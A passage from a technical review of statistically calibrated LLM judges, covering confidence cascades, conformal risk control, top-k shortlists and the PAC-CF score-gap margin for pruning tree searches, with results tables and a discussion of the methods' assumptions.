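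| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The middle method also used the calibration labels, but it was tuned to meet the target exactly, so about half its runs fell below it by chance. The binomial bound adds a safety margin, which reduced coverage by only two points here.

On chatbot answers, the cascade met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs at 63.2% coverage, and GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. This cascade simulated five people and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one simulated person, it cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo alone, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

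### Have newer judges changed the result?

These three judges are all obsolete. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports the closest later test, which used three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 70B. Those models also date from 2024, so the test mainly broadens the evidence rather than updating it. Accepting verdicts at 90% confidence kept the error rate under 10% in only one of 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, with rates ranging from 9.4% to 25.1%.

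Simulated Annotators did less well here. Badshah and colleagues tested it on the two smaller Qwen models and measured AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.69. Averaging the token probabilities over both answer orders gave AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.81 and took two calls instead of five.

Their calibration rule adds $\alpha$ to a running total for each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set, subtracts $1-\alpha$ for each wrong one, and requires the total to reach at least 1. With a 10% limit ($\alpha = 0.1$), ten accepted verdicts are enough if all are correct, and 100 can include nine errors, whereas the binomial test would allow only five. In exchange, the limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the error rate at the threshold from any one set can exceed it.

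Coverage fell sharply as the limit became stricter. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 54% of verdicts with a 10% limit but only 7% with a 5% limit. For the smallest Qwen model, coverage fell from 25% to 2%. A 1% limit would allow almost no pruning on such data.

Part of the problem is that people disagree about which answer is better. Jung and colleagues had several people label a sample of chatbot comparisons. An average of 90% chose the majority answer on pairs the judges accepted, and 82% on pairs where the judges abstained. Even a perfect predictor of the majority would therefore disagree with one person's label about 10% of the time on the accepted pairs. A 1% limit is more realistic for tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code, but these studies didn't test such tasks separately.

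Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, apply a similar method to panels of judges, but they define risk as the share of errors among all comparisons, including those on which the panel abstains. With a 10% limit and 30% coverage, a third of the accepted verdicts could be wrong. If a pipeline discards an option on every accepted verdict, a third of its discards could therefore be mistakes, even though the risk is within the 10% limit.

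Another difficulty with panels is that different models use different ranges of confidence. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which a suitable threshold, measured as distance from an even split, is about 0.05 for one judge and 0.20 for another. With a shared threshold of 0.20, the first judge would almost always abstain. Their method fits a threshold for each judge, then scales all the thresholds together, keeping their ratios fixed, until the panel's vote meets the limit.

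### Why a limit on wrong verdicts doesn't protect a search

This limit applies to one verdict at a time, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of verdicts in a search. If at most 1% of accepted verdicts are wrong and a search discards 30 options, up to 30% of searches could contain a wrong discard.

The limit is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. If a fifth of the comparisons are hard, a judge with a 10% error rate could be wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones.

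Even when the judge's verdict is correct, the search may still need the option it rejected. A guarantee for pruning has to cover the chance that a useful option survives all the steps together.

### Keeping a shortlist

One remedy is to guarantee a minimum probability that the best option stays in the set. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts with 5 to 20 candidate answers. For each labelled case, the researchers record the judge's rank for the answer people preferred. With 99 cases and a 10% limit on the chance of discarding that answer, they take the 90th smallest rank. If that rank is 3, the pipeline keeps the judge's top three answers on every new case, and the preferred answer is among them with at least 90% probability.

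This calculation is an example of conformal prediction, which sets a cutoff by ranking past errors, without modelling how they arise. It assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely. In pruning, it can be used to choose k in a top-k rule. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled cases, and with exactly 99, the pipeline must keep enough answers to include the lowest rank that the correct answer received in any of them.

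To pick one answer from the shortlist, the method then measures the gap between the judge's first and second choices. It accepts the first choice if the gap exceeds a threshold set with the same binomial test. With a 10% error limit at each stage, accepted choices should be right at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. This combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable on confident cases as on the rest. Li and colleagues support that assumption with data but don't prove it.

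Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B on prompts with ten answers each. The two-stage method met the 81% target in 90% to 97% of runs, at 34% to 72% coverage. Versions that applied the binomial test directly to all ten answers met it in only 48% to 79% of runs. The researchers attribute those failures to the judge spreading its probability over many answers, so that its confidence no longer rises with accuracy.

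That explanation is hard to accept, because stopping at the first failed test keeps the guarantee valid even if accuracy doesn't rise with confidence, although coverage may fall. The results table is also inconsistent. For Llama 3 8B on chatbot answers, the one-stage method's agreement averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it reportedly met the 81% target in 47.6% of runs. With that average and spread, at most about 13% of runs could have reached 81%. The shortlist's guarantee doesn't depend on these figures, but they are weak evidence that the second stage improves on the simpler method.

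### One margin for a whole search

Qian and colleagues extend the guarantee from one decision to all the decisions in a search. Their method, PAC-CF, runs the search on a set of calibration tasks with its own pruning turned off. A verifier then identifies which of the scored options led to a solution. At each step with at least one such valid option, the method measures how far the best valid option scored below the highest-scoring option. It records the largest gap for each task. If the gaps on one puzzle are 0, 6 and 12 points, it records 12, because a margin of 12 would have kept a valid option at each of those steps.

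The method records the largest gap from each of 60 tasks and uses the 58th smallest as the margin in a score-gap rule. A new task's largest gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 61, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most $3/61$, or 4.9%. This bound holds regardless of the number of steps or any correlation between them, because the largest gap is taken over the whole run.

As with the rule in SCOPE, the 4.9% is an average over possible calibration sets. If no two tasks have the same gap, there is about a 42% chance that the margin from a particular calibration set of 60 tasks protects fewer than 95% of future tasks, and a 5% chance that it protects fewer than 90%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

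### What the margin saved

The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with five search methods and caps of 100 to 500 model requests per task. The tasks came from Game24, Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and GTA (planning the use of software tools). The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. GTA uses a plan quality score instead of success rate. The savings were measured on tasks where neither version of the search reached the cap.

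| Domain | Change, cap of 100 | Change, cap of 500 | Requests saved, cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.6) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.6) | 12.8% |
| Blocksworld | +3.0 (1.4 to 4.9) | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.2) | 5.7% |
| GTA | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.2) | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.2) | 11.0% |
| Average | +1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) | 9.8% |

Pruning helped most when requests were scarce, probably because the search could use the saved requests on better branches. With a cap of 500 requests, the average benefit was indistinguishable from zero, and pruning clearly hurt results on Game24.

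One search method, ToolTree, accounts for much of the improvement. ToolTree already prunes with a top-k rule, which PAC-CF replaced with its margin. ToolTree's average success then rose by 4.4 points (1.4 to 7.4), and its requests fell by 19%. The average change for the other four methods went from +0.3 points with the smallest cap to −0.9 with the largest. The results therefore support replacing a fixed top-k rule with a calibrated margin more than they support adding pruning to a search that has none.

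The rule usually kept at least one valid option when there was one. In Game24 with a cap of 100, it did so at every step in 461 of 473 searches (97.5%), and in Blocksworld it did so in 494 of 495. But this was partly because it discarded few options. When Qian and colleagues applied the margins to recorded Game24 searches, the margins removed 5% to 13% of all options, depending on the search method.

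The score gap didn't always separate valid options from invalid ones, either. For the search method ToolChain*, the margin removed valid options at about the same rate as options overall (12.3% and 12.9%). For LevinTS, it removed valid options at a higher rate (7.3%, compared with 4.6% overall). The searches probably still worked despite these losses because many steps had more than one valid option.

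### A weaker judge needs a wider margin

Qian and colleagues repeated the tests with Ministral-3-14B, the judge that had failed to find the right city in their travelling salesman study. Requests still fell by 6% to 8% on average, but success changed by between +0.1 and −0.6 points. In Blocksworld, the pruned searches made slightly more requests than the originals and solved slightly fewer tasks.

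Because Ministral was a poor judge, calibration almost turned pruning off. The margins it set reached 90 points on a 100-point scale, so some searches could discard an option only if Ministral scored it near 0 and another near 100.

A small change in the target can undo this protection. For ToolChain* in Blocksworld, lowering the target from 95% to 90% reduced the margin from 90 points to 15. The two settings use the 58th and 55th smallest gaps out of 60, so the drop came from a shift of three calibration tasks. Across all five search methods in Blocksworld, the lower target saved 22% of requests with a cap of 500, but success fell by 7.8 points.

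Even the 95% target may be too loose for valuable tasks. Suppose pruning cuts the cost of a search by 10%, but in 5% of searches it discards every valid option at some step, which always makes the task fail. Pruning is then worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than twice the cost of the search. The measured losses were smaller than in this worst case because a search can sometimes reach a solution from another branch.

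### When the guarantee no longer applies

All these methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though coverage with an 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. The calibration and test questions came from the same source, so the result provides little evidence about a move from maths to coding. Qian and colleagues recommend recalibrating whenever the judge, the search method or the domain changes.

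The binomial test also assumes that verdicts are independent. If 230 error-free verdicts come from only ten searches, they may share the same easy problems and the same features that suit the judge, which would make them much weaker evidence than 230 verdicts from separate searches. PAC-CF avoids this problem by taking one number from each task, but it needs many complete searches.

Labels are harder to get for pruning than for ordinary judging. A person can say which of two answers is better, but labelling a branch requires knowing whether anything below it would have worked. In Game24, an exact calculation can determine this. For a research plan or a long piece of software, a developer may have no verifier, or may have to explore the branches that pruning was meant to avoid in order to label them. Calibration also leaves out tasks on which the original search never reached a step with a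 valid option, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that pruning doesn't change which decisions arise. PAC-CF's margin is calibrated on searches that ran without pruning. Once PAC-CF removes a branch, the search uses its remaining requests elsewhere and may reach steps that the original search never would have. In Game24, ToolTree made 47% fewer requests with PAC-CF but explored about 20% more of the search tree. The guarantee covers only the steps of the original search, while the 97.5% survival rate was measured with pruning on. A developer could recalibrate on pruned searches, but the new margin would change the searches again.
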